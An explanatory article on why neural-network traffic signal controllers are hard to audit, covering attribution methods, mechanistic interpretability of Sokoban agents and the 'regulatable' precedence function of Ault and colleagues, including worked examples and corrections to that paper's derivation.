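# Regulatable control policies: why neural network controllers are hard to audit, and what constrained substitutes offer

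## Control policies and what it takes to regulate one

A control policy is a rule that maps what a system senses to what it does next. A thermostat's policy is to heat when the room is colder than the set temperature and otherwise stop. A traffic signal controller has to weigh dozens of measurements at once, and many researchers now use reinforcement learning to develop its policy. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, usually in a simulator, and adjusts itself towards those that earn reward. The resulting policy is often a deep neural network, a formula with a great many numerical weights set during training. Such networks can control traffic well, but the people responsible for the intersection struggle to predict what the policy will do, explain its past actions, or say what it will never do.

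One response is to replace the network with a constrained substitute, a simpler policy whose form guarantees some property that a person can read or a computer can check. Ault, Hanna and Sharon (2020) proposed one for traffic signals in *Learning an Interpretable Traffic Signal Control Policy* and called it regulatable. In their policy, each measurement always pushes the score of a given action in the same direction, so a longer queue never counts for a green light in some situations and against it in others.

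### A signalised intersection as a control problem

At a crossing of two streets where every approach has through lanes and a left-turn lane, each traffic movement that can receive a green light is called a phase. The phases have standard numbers in American practice. In the State of Oregon's *Signal Operation and Operational Approval*, a manual for signal designers, the main street's through movements are phases 2 and 6 and its left turns are 1 and 5. The side street's through movements are 4 and 8 and its left turns are 3 and 7. Two phases conflict when their paths cross, as a left turn does with oncoming through traffic. A controller therefore gives green to a phase pair, which is two phases that do not conflict. On the main street it can combine phase 1 or 2 with phase 5 or 6, which makes four pairs, and the side street has four more, formed the same way.

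Sources define "phase" differently. Under the official American definition, which the Federal Highway Administration's *Signalized Intersections* (2004) repeats, a phase can cover a combination of movements. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Programmatic Policies from Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Controllers*, use "phase" to mean a whole set of compatible movements, which would be a phase pair in the terms above.

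The state is the information available to the controller at a given moment. Ordinary detectors register little more than the presence of a vehicle at some spot. Ault and colleagues assume richer sensing, from radar, cameras or drivers' phones, which provides four measurements for each lane: the number of vehicles approaching, their average speed, the number standing still, and the total time those have waited. The state also includes the lights now showing. The action is the phase pair to show next. In their simulation of the intersection of State Street and East 4500 South in Murray, Utah, the policy chooses a pair for three seconds at a time. Keeping the current pair is often sensible because changing it takes time for a yellow light and sometimes for an interval in which every light is red.

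After each action, the controller receives a reward, a number that measures how well things went. Here the reward is the reduction in accumulated delay; other designers reward shorter queues or more vehicles served. A good policy earns the largest total over time, with later rewards counting for less. The total is the sum of γᵗ*r*ₜ, where *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t* and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Ault and colleagues set γ to 0.8 for low and medium traffic and to 0.9 for heavy traffic, because clearing a long queue requires planning further ahead. With a decision every three seconds, a reward half a minute away keeps about 11 per cent of its value at 0.8 and about 35 per cent at 0.9.

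A Q-function, written *Q*(*s*, *a*), estimates the total discounted reward of taking action *a* in state *s* and acting optimally afterwards. Deep Q-learning uses a neural network for this function. During training, the controller usually takes the action with the highest current estimate and occasionally a random one, and it stores the state, action, reward and next state at every step. The algorithm then draws random batches of stored steps and moves the network's estimate for each towards a target, which is the reward received plus γ times the value of the best action in the next state. It computes that last value with a second copy of the network, which it updates only at intervals because a target that changes at every step can make training oscillate. After training, the controller computes *Q* for every phase pair and gives green to the pair with the highest value. This rule is simple,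 but the policy is hard to audit because each value depends on the whole network.

### Five things an engineer may want from a policy

Auditing a policy means finding out what it will do, why, and whether it meets stated requirements. For the engineer responsible for the intersection, auditing a policy and acting on the results involves five tasks: predicting the policy's action in a given state, explaining a past action, adjusting the policy locally, limiting it, and proving that a property holds in every state.

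With a pre-timed signal, which runs through a fixed cycle whatever the traffic, she can do all five tasks by hand. She can use the clock to predict the next action and explain the last one, and she can see from the timing plan that every movement gets its green once a cycle. But ignoring traffic causes a lot of avoidable delay. Ault and colleagues cite earlier work in which a learned controller cut vehicle delay by up to 73 per cent compared with fixed timing. Once a policy responds to traffic, she may be able to do some of the five tasks but not others.

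Anyone who has a neural network can feed it a state and read off the action, but this predicts its behavior only one state at a time. An engineer who wants to know how the traffic signal will behave when a stadium empties needs some understanding of the rule itself. Researchers call the relevant property simulatability. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) asked whether a person could take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the output. He noted that this test combines two quantities, the work needed for a single decision and the size of the whole model. A full decision tree ten levels deep, for example, contains 1,023 yes-or-no questions but uses only ten to decide any one case. Lipton concluded that no type of model is inherently readable, and that a deep tree or an unwieldy list of rules could be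 less transparent than a compact neural network.

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) measured both halves of this idea in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*. They rewrote several kinds of policies as plain step-by-step Python code, then timed one decision and counted the bytes. On simple control tasks, trees ran faster than small networks, but a network could take up fewer bytes than a tree with a similar number of parameters. Seconds and bytes on a processor may not track human effort, though Kohler and colleagues argue that their rankings agree with earlier user studies. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) uses "simulatability" in a second sense, to mean the degree to which an explanation helps someone predict a model's outputs. This is a property of the explanation, and it can be high even for a model nobody could work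 through by hand.

Explaining a past action is a separate task. Ault and colleagues describe a case in which cars have piled up in the eastbound left-turn lane and the light has still not changed. Their small example policy chooses between letting westbound and eastbound traffic go. It scores each option by adding up terms for queue length, approaching vehicles, waiting time and average speed, with separate terms for the through lanes and the left-turn lanes. Westbound wins by 22.53 to 19.31, and the largest single term, 11.04, comes from the speed of vehicles approaching in the westbound left-turn lane. Without that term eastbound would have won, so it is the reason for the choice in a strong sense. A Q-network would produce only the two totals, with no breakdown. Separate tools can explain the network's choice afterwards, but Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards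 a Research Community in Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* that such explanations may misrepresent the decision process. Lipton makes a similar observation about people, who readily explain their decisions but whose explanations reveal little about how their brains reached them.

The same example illustrates local adjustment. Suppose the eastbound left-turn lane is too short for its usual queue, so waiting cars block the through lane. The engineer can raise the weight on that queue. Its term in the score is 5.32 and eastbound trails by 3.22, so multiplying the weight by a little over 1.6 would have switched the light. This changes the weight on only one measurement, but it affects the score whenever cars are standing in that lane, including in some states where the old decision was better. The policies of Xie and colleagues allow a different kind of adjustment. They use one scoring formula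 for all intersections and add a fixed bias for each phase at each intersection; at one site in Hangzhou, the biases ranged from 0.42 for the most favoured phases to −0.34 for the least. Changing one of these biases favours or penalises one phase at one site without changing the shared formula. A neural network generally has no single weight that represents the eastbound left-turn queue, so the usual remedy is to change the reward or the training data, retrain, and check what else has changed.

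Engineers can limit what a policy does without understanding how it works. Most American signals organise their phases in a ring-and-barrier structure, which stops conflicting movements from running together. In the set-up of Ault and colleagues, the policy can choose only among compatible phase pairs, and the yellow light comes on automatically. A network limited in this way cannot show green to crossing streams, however strange its values are. But these limits prevent only what their rules cover, so the policy could still leave a side street on red for ten minutes unless another rule sets a maximum green or maximum wait. The conventional controller that Ault and colleagues used for comparison has such a rule, a 300-second maximum green.

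It is also possible to prove that a controller has a property without understanding its individual decisions. *Stability-Preserving Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneity-Aware Composite Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control* (2026) builds on max-pressure control, a classic method that gives green where the queues upstream most exceed those downstream. The controller blends several versions of this rule, and a learned policy sets the proportions. The paper proves that queues across the network remain stable for any average demand strictly within the range the controller can serve. The proof holds for any learned policy, provided that the proportions are valid and do not depend on future information, so engineers could retrain or replace the policy without redoing the proof. However, the theorem does not explain why the blend changed at a particular moment, and its guarantee about long-run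 queues does not limit how long an individual driver waits.

Other proofs concern single actions. In an example from Kohler and colleagues, a solver checks the policy of a simulated moon lander by searching for any state in which the craft is close to the ground and the policy pushes it further down. If the solver finds such a state, there is a risk of a crash, and if it proves that none exists, the policy passes this check for every state in the range. An engineer could similarly check whether a traffic policy ever keeps the light green for an empty street while twenty cars wait on the other. People still have to come up with these queries, and Kohler and colleagues regard designing queries that cover every risk as an open problem.

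### Interpretable, explainable, verifiable, regulatable

Four adjectives roughly correspond to these tasks. A policy is interpretable if a person can see from the policy itself how it gets from state to action. It is explainable if someone can give reasons for what it does, perhaps with a separate tool and after the fact. It is verifiable if a computer can prove that it has stated properties over a whole range of states. "Regulatable", the narrowest of the four, comes from Ault and colleagues. In a regulatable policy, each measurement pushes each score in a fixed direction, so an engineer can relate a change of lights to a change in traffic and can tune the response to a single measurement. The max-pressure controller is verifiable in one respect but not interpretable, and a neural network with an explanation tool may be only explainable.

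Not everyone distinguishes these terms in the same way. Lipton wrote in 2016 that interpretability had "no formal technical meaning", and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still calls the concept ill-defined. *GFGE* (2026), a paper on unifying explanation methods, finds that some researchers treat interpretability as a precondition of explainability, some hold the reverse, and others use the words as synonyms. Even "explanation" lacks an agreed definition, according to *Position* (2026), whose survey of researchers and practitioners drew 34 responses naming 40 distinct methods in total. Interpretability has also been tied to verification, with Pablo Barceló and others proposing in 2020 to measure how interpretable a model is by the computation needed to verify its properties.

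This disagreement is partly about words, but also about whether it is enough to explain an opaque model after the fact. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) recounts Cynthia Rudin's 2019 argument that researchers should give up such explanations and build models that are interpretable from the start. Anyone who accepts her argument will want to deploy a constrained substitute instead of a neural network, while those who find later explanations good enough can keep the network.

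Ault and colleagues noted little agreement on what interpretability means. They thought the right kind of model depends on the application, and they defined a property specifically for traffic control. Interpretability was a pressing concern there because government transportation agencies are liable for drivers' safety and mobility. The researchers expected these agencies to reject any controller they could not interpret and regulate, however well it performed in simulation.

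The paper explicitly assumes that a regulatable policy is also interpretable, and Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, describes this as an assumption too. The policy would probably fail Lipton's test. An engineer could tell from the version for the Murray intersection whether a longer queue raises or lowers a given score, but it has 352 tunable parameters, so she would need a computer to find out which phase pair it selects.

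## Why a neural network policy is hard to audit

When a neural network controls the intersection, an engineer usually cannot tell from its formula even whether a longer queue raises or lowers a score. This is one of several obstacles to auditing the network.

### Weights that mean nothing on their own

A neural network is made of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice is relu(*z*), which equals *z* when *z* is positive and 0 otherwise. The outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next.

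Suppose a network for a traffic signal takes in 50 measurements, has two layers of 100 units and ends in eight scores, one for each phase pair. It contains 16,008 weights and constants. The queue in the eastbound left-turn lane enters through 100 of the weights, one for each unit in the first layer, and each of those units also receives the other 49 measurements. If the engineer doubles all 100 weights, some units switch on and others switch off. The effect on the eight scores then depends on the rest of the state, so she can't count on doubling the importance of the queue.

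The size of a weight in a ReLU network is partly arbitrary. Because relu(10*z*) equals 10 relu(*z*), multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves the policy exactly the same.

Local adjustment is therefore hard, and small changes to the weights can have larger effects than their size suggests. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for the Analysis of Reinforcement Learning*, De Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen (2023) studied a controller for a simulated Cessna Citation jet that has a single hidden layer of ten units and keeps learning during flight. Near the stall, the controller's response to the aircraft's pitch angle changed noticeably over a period in which no weight moved by more than 10 per cent of the size of the largest weight. Retraining can also be unreliable. On one of the study's three manoeuvres, about half of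 the training runs failed.

### An input whose influence reverses

Two units are enough to make a score that rises and then falls. Take one input *x* and the network

*f*(*x*) = relu(*x*) − 2 relu(*x* − 1).

Between 0 and 1 the second term is zero, so *f*(*x*) = *x* and the score rises from 0 to 1. Above 1 both units are active, so *f*(*x*) = *x* − 2(*x* − 1) = 2 − *x* and the score falls, reaching 0 at *x* = 2 and becoming negative after that.

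Let *x* be the queue on a side street, counted in tens of cars, and let *f*(*x*) be the score for giving that street green. Suppose the main street's score stays at 0.5. The side street gets the green when more than 5 and fewer than 15 cars are waiting. With 16, its light stays red, so the queue grows and the score drops further. At 20 cars, the score is the same as for an empty street. The light will turn green only if the main street's score falls or an outside rule, such as a maximum wait, forces the change.

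This makes the policy hard to predict. An engineer who tested queues of up to ten cars would conclude that a longer queue always favors a green light, and she would be wrong about the long queues that worry her most. It also makes the lights hard to explain by queue length, since the light turns green when the sixth car arrives and red again when the sixteenth does.

The turning point can also move. In relu(*x*) − 2 relu(*x* − *y*), the score peaks where *x* equals *y*. If *y* is the queue on another street, a chart of the score against *x* alone changes whenever that queue does. Larger networks can have many such turns, because a big enough relu network can exactly reproduce any function made of straight pieces, as Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues note in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022).

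A reversal may be sensible. If a very long queue means that the road ahead is blocked, a green light would be wasted on it. But an auditor can't tell from the list of weights whether a reversal is a useful rule or an accident of training. Software can search a network for reversals, though the computation required can grow steeply with the network's size.

### Good averages and rare states

Training aims at a high average reward, and rare disasters barely change an average. A traffic signal that makes a decision every three seconds makes 864,000 in a 30-day month. If a nearby stadium empties for ten minutes that month, 200 of those decisions, or about 0.02 per cent, fall in that period. Even if each of the 200 caused ten times the delay of an ordinary decision, the monthly average would get worse by only about 0.2 per cent, which a test based on average delay could easily miss. Random batches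 of stored steps used in training also contain few examples from the stadium period, so the network's estimates for it rest mostly on other kinds of traffic.

A clear case comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied a network that had learned the game on 10 by 10 boards. On a simple zigzag corridor, it succeeded on boards of up to 15 by 15 and failed on every larger one. It solved another layout at 20 by 20 but not at 30 by 30. To run the network on larger boards, the researchers had to replace its output layer with a small substitute that chose the same move as the original 77.9 per cent of the time. The substitute probably did not cause these failures, because the researchers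 could see the network's internal plan fade out before it reached the far side of the board.

Someone who had watched the network solve boards of the usual size would have had no reason to expect a limit of 15. Neural traffic controllers can fail similarly when engineers move them to another city. In both cases, the policy's good record does not bound what it does in states outside that record.

### Saliency maps and SHAP

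An engineer who cannot read the weights can use an attribution method, which scores each input's contribution to an output. Saulières distinguishes explanations of a whole policy, of a sequence of events and of a single action. Attributions mostly explain single actions, so even a perfect one would explain only one decision at a time.

For a network that works from images, the attribution is usually a saliency map, a heat map of the parts of the picture that matter most. One way to make it is to blur small patches of the picture and measure how much each blur changes the network's output. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) tested how well such maps explain reinforcement learning agents that play Atari video games. They first surveyed the literature and found 46 claims based on saliency maps in 11 papers. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of the agent's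 behavior, and only three came with any further experiment.

Atrey and colleagues then ran the missing experiments, using a version of the games in which researchers can set the position of every object. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. A popular account held that agents learn to open a tunnel through the wall and aim for it, and the maps are bright around the tunnel. But when the researchers shifted the wall sideways, the bright area faded if the tunnel moved left and grew stronger if it moved right. The agent's sensitivity seemed to depend on a place on the screen at least as much as on the tunnel.

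In Amidar, a maze game with enemies, the saliency maps highlighted the displayed score. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. After each change the agent earned less reward, usually because it died early, but the maps looked almost the same. Correlations between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.04 to 0.27, and only one was statistically significant. The researchers also moved enemies closer to the player and further away, which barely changed how brightly the maps marked them. They concluded that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses, and that explanations need separate experiments.

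They tested one kind of agent on two games, using only screen images as input. For a signal controller that works from a few dozen numbers, no one has to decide which pixels make up a tunnel. Still, the practice they criticised has continued. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the use of saliency maps on such agents as primarily exploratory and tries to make it more systematic.

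SHAP, a popular method for numerical inputs, is based on the Shapley value from game theory. It treats the inputs as becoming known one at a time, in random order. Each input is credited with the change in the output when it becomes known, averaged over all possible orders. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) illustrates the idea with a parliament in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. Any two parties make a majority, so each party completes the majority in a third of the orders and receives a credit of 1/3. The credits always add up to the difference between the actual output and a baseline.

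That property makes SHAP a poor guide to reversals. In the two-unit network, with an empty street as the baseline, the only input receives all the credit. At 15 cars the credit is *f*(1.5) − *f*(0) = 0.5, which is positive even though one more car would lower the score. At 20 cars the credit is 0, which suggests that the queue has no influence, but one more car would again lower the score.

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the problem is general. Their theorem covers SHAP and any other method whose credits add up in this way and which treats inputs separately whenever the model does. For models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, a person who sees only the credits cannot be sure of doing better than random guessing on whether raising an input would raise the output, because two models can have the same credits and opposite behavior. This is a worst-case result, and the methods might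 work better on the networks that training produces, but the team also found failures in experiments on eight standard datasets of tables and images.

Slopes are more reliable for tiny changes. With nine cars waiting, the slope of *f* is correctly positive, but five more cars would lower the score from 0.9 to 0.6. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend repeatedly querying the model directly on the exact question of interest. This is easy for one state and one lane, but trying just ten values of each of 50 measurements, in every combination, would take 10⁵⁰ queries.

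Measurements outside control support the same conclusion. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared the credit SHAP assigned to each of 116 internal features with the effect of altering that feature. The credits correlated modestly with the size of the effects (0.26 to 0.28) but had no significant relation to their direction, which an engineer needs to know when deciding whether to increase or decrease a weight.

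An explanation can also address the wrong quantity. Beechey and colleagues distinguish an agent's behavior, the outcomes it brings about and its predictions of those outcomes, and argue that earlier uses of Shapley values often confused the three. A *Q*-value is a prediction. If heavy traffic everywhere lowers the *Q*-values of westbound and eastbound green by the same amount, Shapley values will credit it with a large effect on each prediction, though it has no effect on which direction gets the green. Computing Shapley values also requires treating some inputs as unknown. A common method replaces them with values from other situations, which could give the network a state with no standing cars but five minutes of accumulated waiting.

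De Haro Pizarroso and van Kampen tested the explanation that SHAP gave of the jet controller. SHAP produced nearly straight lines, suggesting that each control surface responded in proportion to each input. They built a controller from those lines, fed it the recorded flight data and compared its commands with the real ones. The match was close for rolling manoeuvres but poor for pitch control near the stall, and in one case the rebuilt controller missed a second rhythm in the elevator's movement. The errors arose because SHAP assumes fixed weights, while this controller kept adjusting its own. Splitting the data into shorter segments repaired much of the error. A signal controller with frozen weights would not have this particular fault, but nobody would have noticed it here without the comparison.

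### Taking a Sokoban player apart

Researchers can also try to work out what a network computes internally. Two groups did this in 2025 for networks of the same design that play Sokoban. The design has three layers of 32 channels each and applies them three times before every move. Each channel is a grid of numbers, one for each square of the board. In the version Taufeeque and colleagues studied, the output layer alone has about 0.8 million parameters, and the published layer sizes imply more than a million in total. The design includes no explicit model of the game and no planning procedure.

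*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take a network's internal numbers and predict something a person can name. These probes predicted whether the agent would later push a box off a given square, and in which direction. The researchers' preferred probes used only the 32 numbers that one layer holds for that square, and they did far better than probes that worked from the board itself. Together, the predictions traced routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent wait five moves before acting, the routes became more accurate, as one would expect if the network was still searching.

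A probe can detect information that a network contains but does not use, so the team also tested whether changing the network's activations changed the agent's behaviour. In levels designed with a short route and a long one, they added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares of the short route and its pattern for the correct direction to the start of the long one. In the last layer, this made the agent take the long route in 98.8 per cent of cases and push a box along the long route in 80.6 per cent. Random patterns of similar strength succeeded in 27.8 and 4.1 per cent.

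Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels by hand, without probes, and identified 59 that hold the plan. A high number at a square of a "box right" channel, for instance, means that the agent intends to push a box right from there. When they erased what these 59 channels had carried over from the previous step, the share of puzzles solved fell by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent. Erasing a random 37 of the planning channels reduced it by 41.3 per cent, so the number of channels erased does not fully explain the difference.

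Next they examined the weights that connect the channels. Some of these weights extend a route square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Walls produce negative numbers, which spread back along a route and erase it. Where two routes compete, the stronger suppresses the weaker. Four other networks trained from different random starting weights had the same mechanism.

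This is real progress on auditing. The researchers could explain why the network fails on large boards, and they could improve its performance there. Multiplying the weights that maintain the plan by 1.2 let it solve the zigzag at sizes up to 25 by 25, although larger factors could make its plans chaotic. They also found that the network picks whichever route connects first, which is usually but not always the shorter one. When they planted two half-built routes in its memory, it chose a 13-square route over a 7-square one. Watching ordinary games, even a large number of them, would probably not reveal this.

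But the account is incomplete where an auditor would most want it. Twenty-one channels have no clear meaning. Taufeeque and colleagues cannot say when the agent will leave one box for another, and sometimes a slight change to an obstacle or to the agent's position switches the plan for no reason they can find. Sokoban networks are also unusually easy to interpret because their channels line up with the squares of the board. A network that takes in a list of queue lengths and speeds has no such spatial layout. The team warns that other designs and other games may produce quite different algorithms.

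### Small networks and better tools

A network is not always harder to read than the alternatives. Anyone can graph the two-unit network, and its reversal is dangerous only when it sits among thousands of other weights. The ten-unit jet controller was mostly readable once its examiners accounted for its learning. As Lipton points out, a compact network can be more transparent than a very deep tree.

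*Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) disputes this conclusion without criticising any measurement. Unlike Kohler and colleagues, it does not treat trees and networks as equally valid, because it holds that studies with human subjects have consistently found trees easier to interpret. It cites two works for this claim, but one of them, Lipton's essay, is a conceptual argument rather than a study with human subjects. A fair comparison would have to hold size and performance constant, but many published trees and networks differ in both.

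The tools are improving too, and much of the recent work concerns robots. Many robot policies are now vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) used probes on such models to locate a fault that watching the robot would not have revealed. The probes could recover the link between instruction and scene with over 99 per cent success, so the fault had to lie later, in the part that generates actions.

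Other groups use sparse autoencoders, which re-express a network's internal numbers as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. *RoboIRS* (2026) describes how researchers separated features for reusable movements from features that had memorised particular episodes, and confirmed some of the features by altering them and watching the robot respond. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) starts from features that its researchers chose in advance, and reports that earlier work had steered a robot's speed and height in this way. It also calls the field "significantly underexplored". A feature that controls speed would let an engineer make some of the local adjustments that she cannot make through single weights, but she would still have to find out what else changing it affects in untested states.

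Work on driving is at an earlier stage. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses linear probes to connect a driving policy's internal mistakes about surrounding vehicles with the path it plans for its own vehicle. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) examines whether sparse autoencoders can find useful structure in driving models that lack a language component, which it says earlier research had left unclear. Developers of such models have mostly offered extra outputs or written reasoning as explanations, but neither identifies the internal features the planner uses to choose a path.

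## The regulatable function: definition, formula and limits

Ault and colleagues restrict the formula that scores the phase pairs before training, instead of looking for order in a network after it has been trained. They call this formula a precedence function. It takes the state and a phase pair and returns a number, and the policy gives green to the pair with the highest number. A Q-function can serve as a precedence function, but the scores only have to rank the best pair highest, not predict rewards.

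### One direction for each variable

Under Definition 1 of the paper, a precedence function *g* is regulatable if its slope in every state variable *s*ᵢ keeps one sign. The slope is the partial derivative ∂*g*/∂*s*ᵢ, the rate at which the score changes when *s*ᵢ changes and every other variable stays fixed. It must exist, and it must satisfy one of two conditions:

- ∂*g*/∂*s*ᵢ ≥ 0 in every possible state, or
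- ∂*g*/∂*s*ᵢ ≤ 0 in every possible state.

The printed definition requires a derivative that is "either non-negative or non-positive for any possible assignment of s". Read literally, this excludes nothing, because every number is either non-negative or non-positive. The definition then adds that the function is monotonic in the state variables, which shows that the sign must be the same in all states. The two-unit network relu(*x*) − 2 relu(*x* − 1) fails this test because its slope is 1 for short queues and −1 for long ones.

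The definition still allows the size of a slope to vary from state to state, and its direction to differ between variables and between phase pairs. For example, the queue multiplied by the average waiting time is a regulatable score, even though each car counts for more when the cars have waited longer.

### The formula, term by term

The formula they tested describes the traffic at each phase with six variables: the number of stopped vehicles, the number approaching, the total time the stopped vehicles have waited, their average waiting time, the number of stopped vehicles per lane, and the average speed of the approaching vehicles. Each variable covers only the lanes that the phase serves. In slightly simplified notation, Equation 1 gives a phase pair the score

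*g* = [Σ (*w* *s*)ᵖ] × [Σ (*v* *f*)ʳ].

The first bracket has twelve terms, one for each of the six variables at each of the two phases. Each variable *s* has its own weight *w* and exponent *p*. The exponent sets how fast a contribution grows with its variable. When a queue doubles, its contribution doubles if *p* is 1, grows by about 41 per cent if *p* is 0.5, and quadruples if *p* is 2.

The second bracket accounts for the time lost in changing the lights. It contains four flags *f*, one for each kind of clearance that a change to this pair could require. Full clearance is an interval in which every light is red. Partial clearance means that some of the pair's phases have to wait before they turn green. Permissive clearance is a shorter wait of the same kind, commonly because a left turn that yields to oncoming traffic is still running. The last flag means that no clearance is needed.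 Exactly one flag equals 1 and the others equal 0; if two kinds apply, the one listed earlier counts. With positive exponents, the zero flags add nothing, so the bracket reduces to a single multiplier, *v*ʳ for the active flag.

Suppose this multiplier is 1 for the pair now showing green and 0.8 for a rival pair that needs full clearance. The rival's traffic terms must add up to more than 1.25 times those of the current pair before the lights change. If the current pair's total is 20, the rival needs more than 25, and if it is 100, the rival needs more than 125, so the lead required for a change grows with the traffic. The formula doesn't force the multiplier below 1, so if a penalty for clearance is useful, it has to come from tuning.

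Each phase pair has 2 × 12 + 8 = 32 parameters, twelve for each phase and eight for clearance. The standard intersection has eight phase pairs and therefore 256 parameters. The Murray intersection also has permissive left turns for northbound and southbound traffic, which bring the total to eleven compatible pairs and 352 parameters. Some of these parameters are redundant. The clearance parameters *v* and *r* matter only through *v*ʳ, so one parameter could replace them.

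Each pair of phases has its own weights and exponents. For example, phase 2 can run with phase 5 or phase 6, and its queue has a separate weight and exponent in each pair, so the same cars can count for more in one pair's score than in the other's.

Equation 1 is much narrower than Definition 1. Apart from the clearance multiplier, it adds up separate contributions, so an extra stopped car adds the same amount whether the approaching traffic is fast or slow. It cannot represent a queue multiplied by a waiting time, or a queue that counts only once it reaches the previous junction. A very long queue that indicates a blocked road ahead would still raise the score, unless designers added the downstream queue as a separate variable. Ault and colleagues found that the formula was a very limited approximation of Q-values, though in simulation a tuned version controlled traffic almost as well as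 a neural network. The formula belongs to a family of predefined polynomial forms fitted to neural controllers, which Xie and colleagues consider often too restrictive for complex decision logic.

### Lemma 1 and its conditions

Lemma 1 states that Equation 1 is regulatable. The proof differentiates the score with respect to one variable and obtains

∂*g*/∂*s* = *w* *p* *s*ᵖ⁻¹ × (clearance bracket).

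All six variables are counts, times or speeds, so *s* is never negative, and neither is *s*ᵖ⁻¹. The other factors do not depend on the traffic, so their product is a constant whose sign determines the sign of the derivative in every state.

The printed derivative mistakenly has *w* where the chain rule gives *w*ᵖ. The conclusion still holds for a positive weight, since both terms are then positive. However, the argument depends on several conditions, and the only one mentioned in the lemma is that inputs are non-negative.

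That condition matters if a designer adds other measurements. Xie and colleagues use pressure, which is the traffic upstream minus the traffic downstream and so can be negative. With an exponent of 2, a pressure term would fall as pressure rose from −5 to 0, then rise as pressure increased further.

Negative weights cause a different problem, because a term may then have no real value. A weight of −2, a queue of 3 and an exponent of 0.5, for example, require the square root of −6. Whole-number exponents avoid this, but they may surprise an engineer who reads a minus sign as a penalty. With an exponent of 2, (−*s*)² equals *s*², so the term raises the score, although the derivative as printed implies that it lowers it. Tuning also changes the exponents in small steps, so it would rarely leave one at exactly 2 or 3.

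If *p* lies between 0 and 1, the slope becomes infinite as *s* approaches 0, so the derivative that Definition 1 requires does not exist for an empty lane. This is a technicality, because the score still rises as *s* increases. A negative exponent is a more serious problem, because a lane contributes less as more cars stop in it. With *p* = −1 and *w* = 1, one stopped car contributes 1, ten cars contribute 0.1, and an empty lane requires division by zero.

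The clearance bracket is constant only while the current lights, which are also an input, stay the same. If the bracket were positive for one kind of clearance and negative for another, a longer queue would count toward a green light under some current lights and against it under others.

Keeping all weights and exponents positive removes all these problems except the infinite slope at zero. It also gives a stronger guarantee than the lemma does, because every variable then raises the score of the pairs that serve it. The published training algorithm starts every parameter at 1 but includes no step to keep the parameters positive.

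### Changing one decision by hand

In the example of the crowded eastbound left-turn lane, Ault and colleagues use a simpler, linear form, with every exponent equal to 1 and no clearance term. The scores of 22.53 for westbound and 19.31 for eastbound break down as follows.

| Lanes | Stopped | Approaching | Waiting time | Speed | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Westbound through | 0.00 | 2.10 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 2.43 |
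| Westbound left turn | 3.64 | 0.77 | 4.65 | 11.04 | 20.10 |
| Eastbound through | 1.25 | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.00 | 1.98 |
| Eastbound left turn | 5.32 | 1.67 | 10.34 | 0.00 | 17.33 |

The entries add up to the scores, so each must be a contribution, meaning a weight multiplied by a measurement. The accompanying text incorrectly describes them as tuned parameters.

An engineer could close the gap of 3.22 points by raising the weight on the eastbound left-turn queue by about 61 per cent. The waiting-time term for that lane is larger, so raising its weight by just over 31 per cent would also be enough. Alternatively, the engineer could cut the weight on westbound left-turn speed by just over 29 per cent. Raising the weight on eastbound left-turn speed would have no effect here, because that contribution is zero.

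The arithmetic is harder in Equation 1 because the weight sits inside the power, so multiplying *w* by some factor multiplies the contribution by that factor to the power *p*. To add 3.22 points to the queue's 5.32, she would have to multiply the weight by about 1.27 if the exponent were 2, and by about 2.58 if it were 0.5. She can still predict the direction of the change without knowing the exponent, but not its size.

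### Monotone scores and the choices they produce

Drivers see the lights but not the scores, so it matters what monotone scores imply about the lights. Ault and colleagues do not analyse this, but short calculations establish the consequences below.

Definition 1 does not require the slopes to have sensible signs. If each pair's score is minus the number of vehicles stopped at its phases, every slope is −1 or 0 and the policy is regulatable. But this policy gives green to the shortest queues, so a street full of waiting cars could be held at red indefinitely while an empty one gets green. Xie and colleagues do require that more demand at a phase never lower its score, although they check this only at sampled states.

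Even with sensible signs, monotone scores can produce non-monotone choices when two phase pairs share a variable. Let *s* be the queue at phase 2, in tens of cars. Suppose the pair of phases 2 and 6 scores 2*s*, and the pair of phases 2 and 5 scores *s*² + 0.75, where the 0.75 comes from cars waiting at phase 5. Both scores rise with the queue and fit Equation 1.

| Queue at phase 2 | Score of 2 and 6 | Score of 2 and 5 | Green goes to |
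|---|---|---|---|
| 0 cars | 0 | 0.75 | 2 and 5 |
| 10 cars | 2 | 1.75 | 2 and 6 |
| 20 cars | 4 | 4.75 | 2 and 5 |

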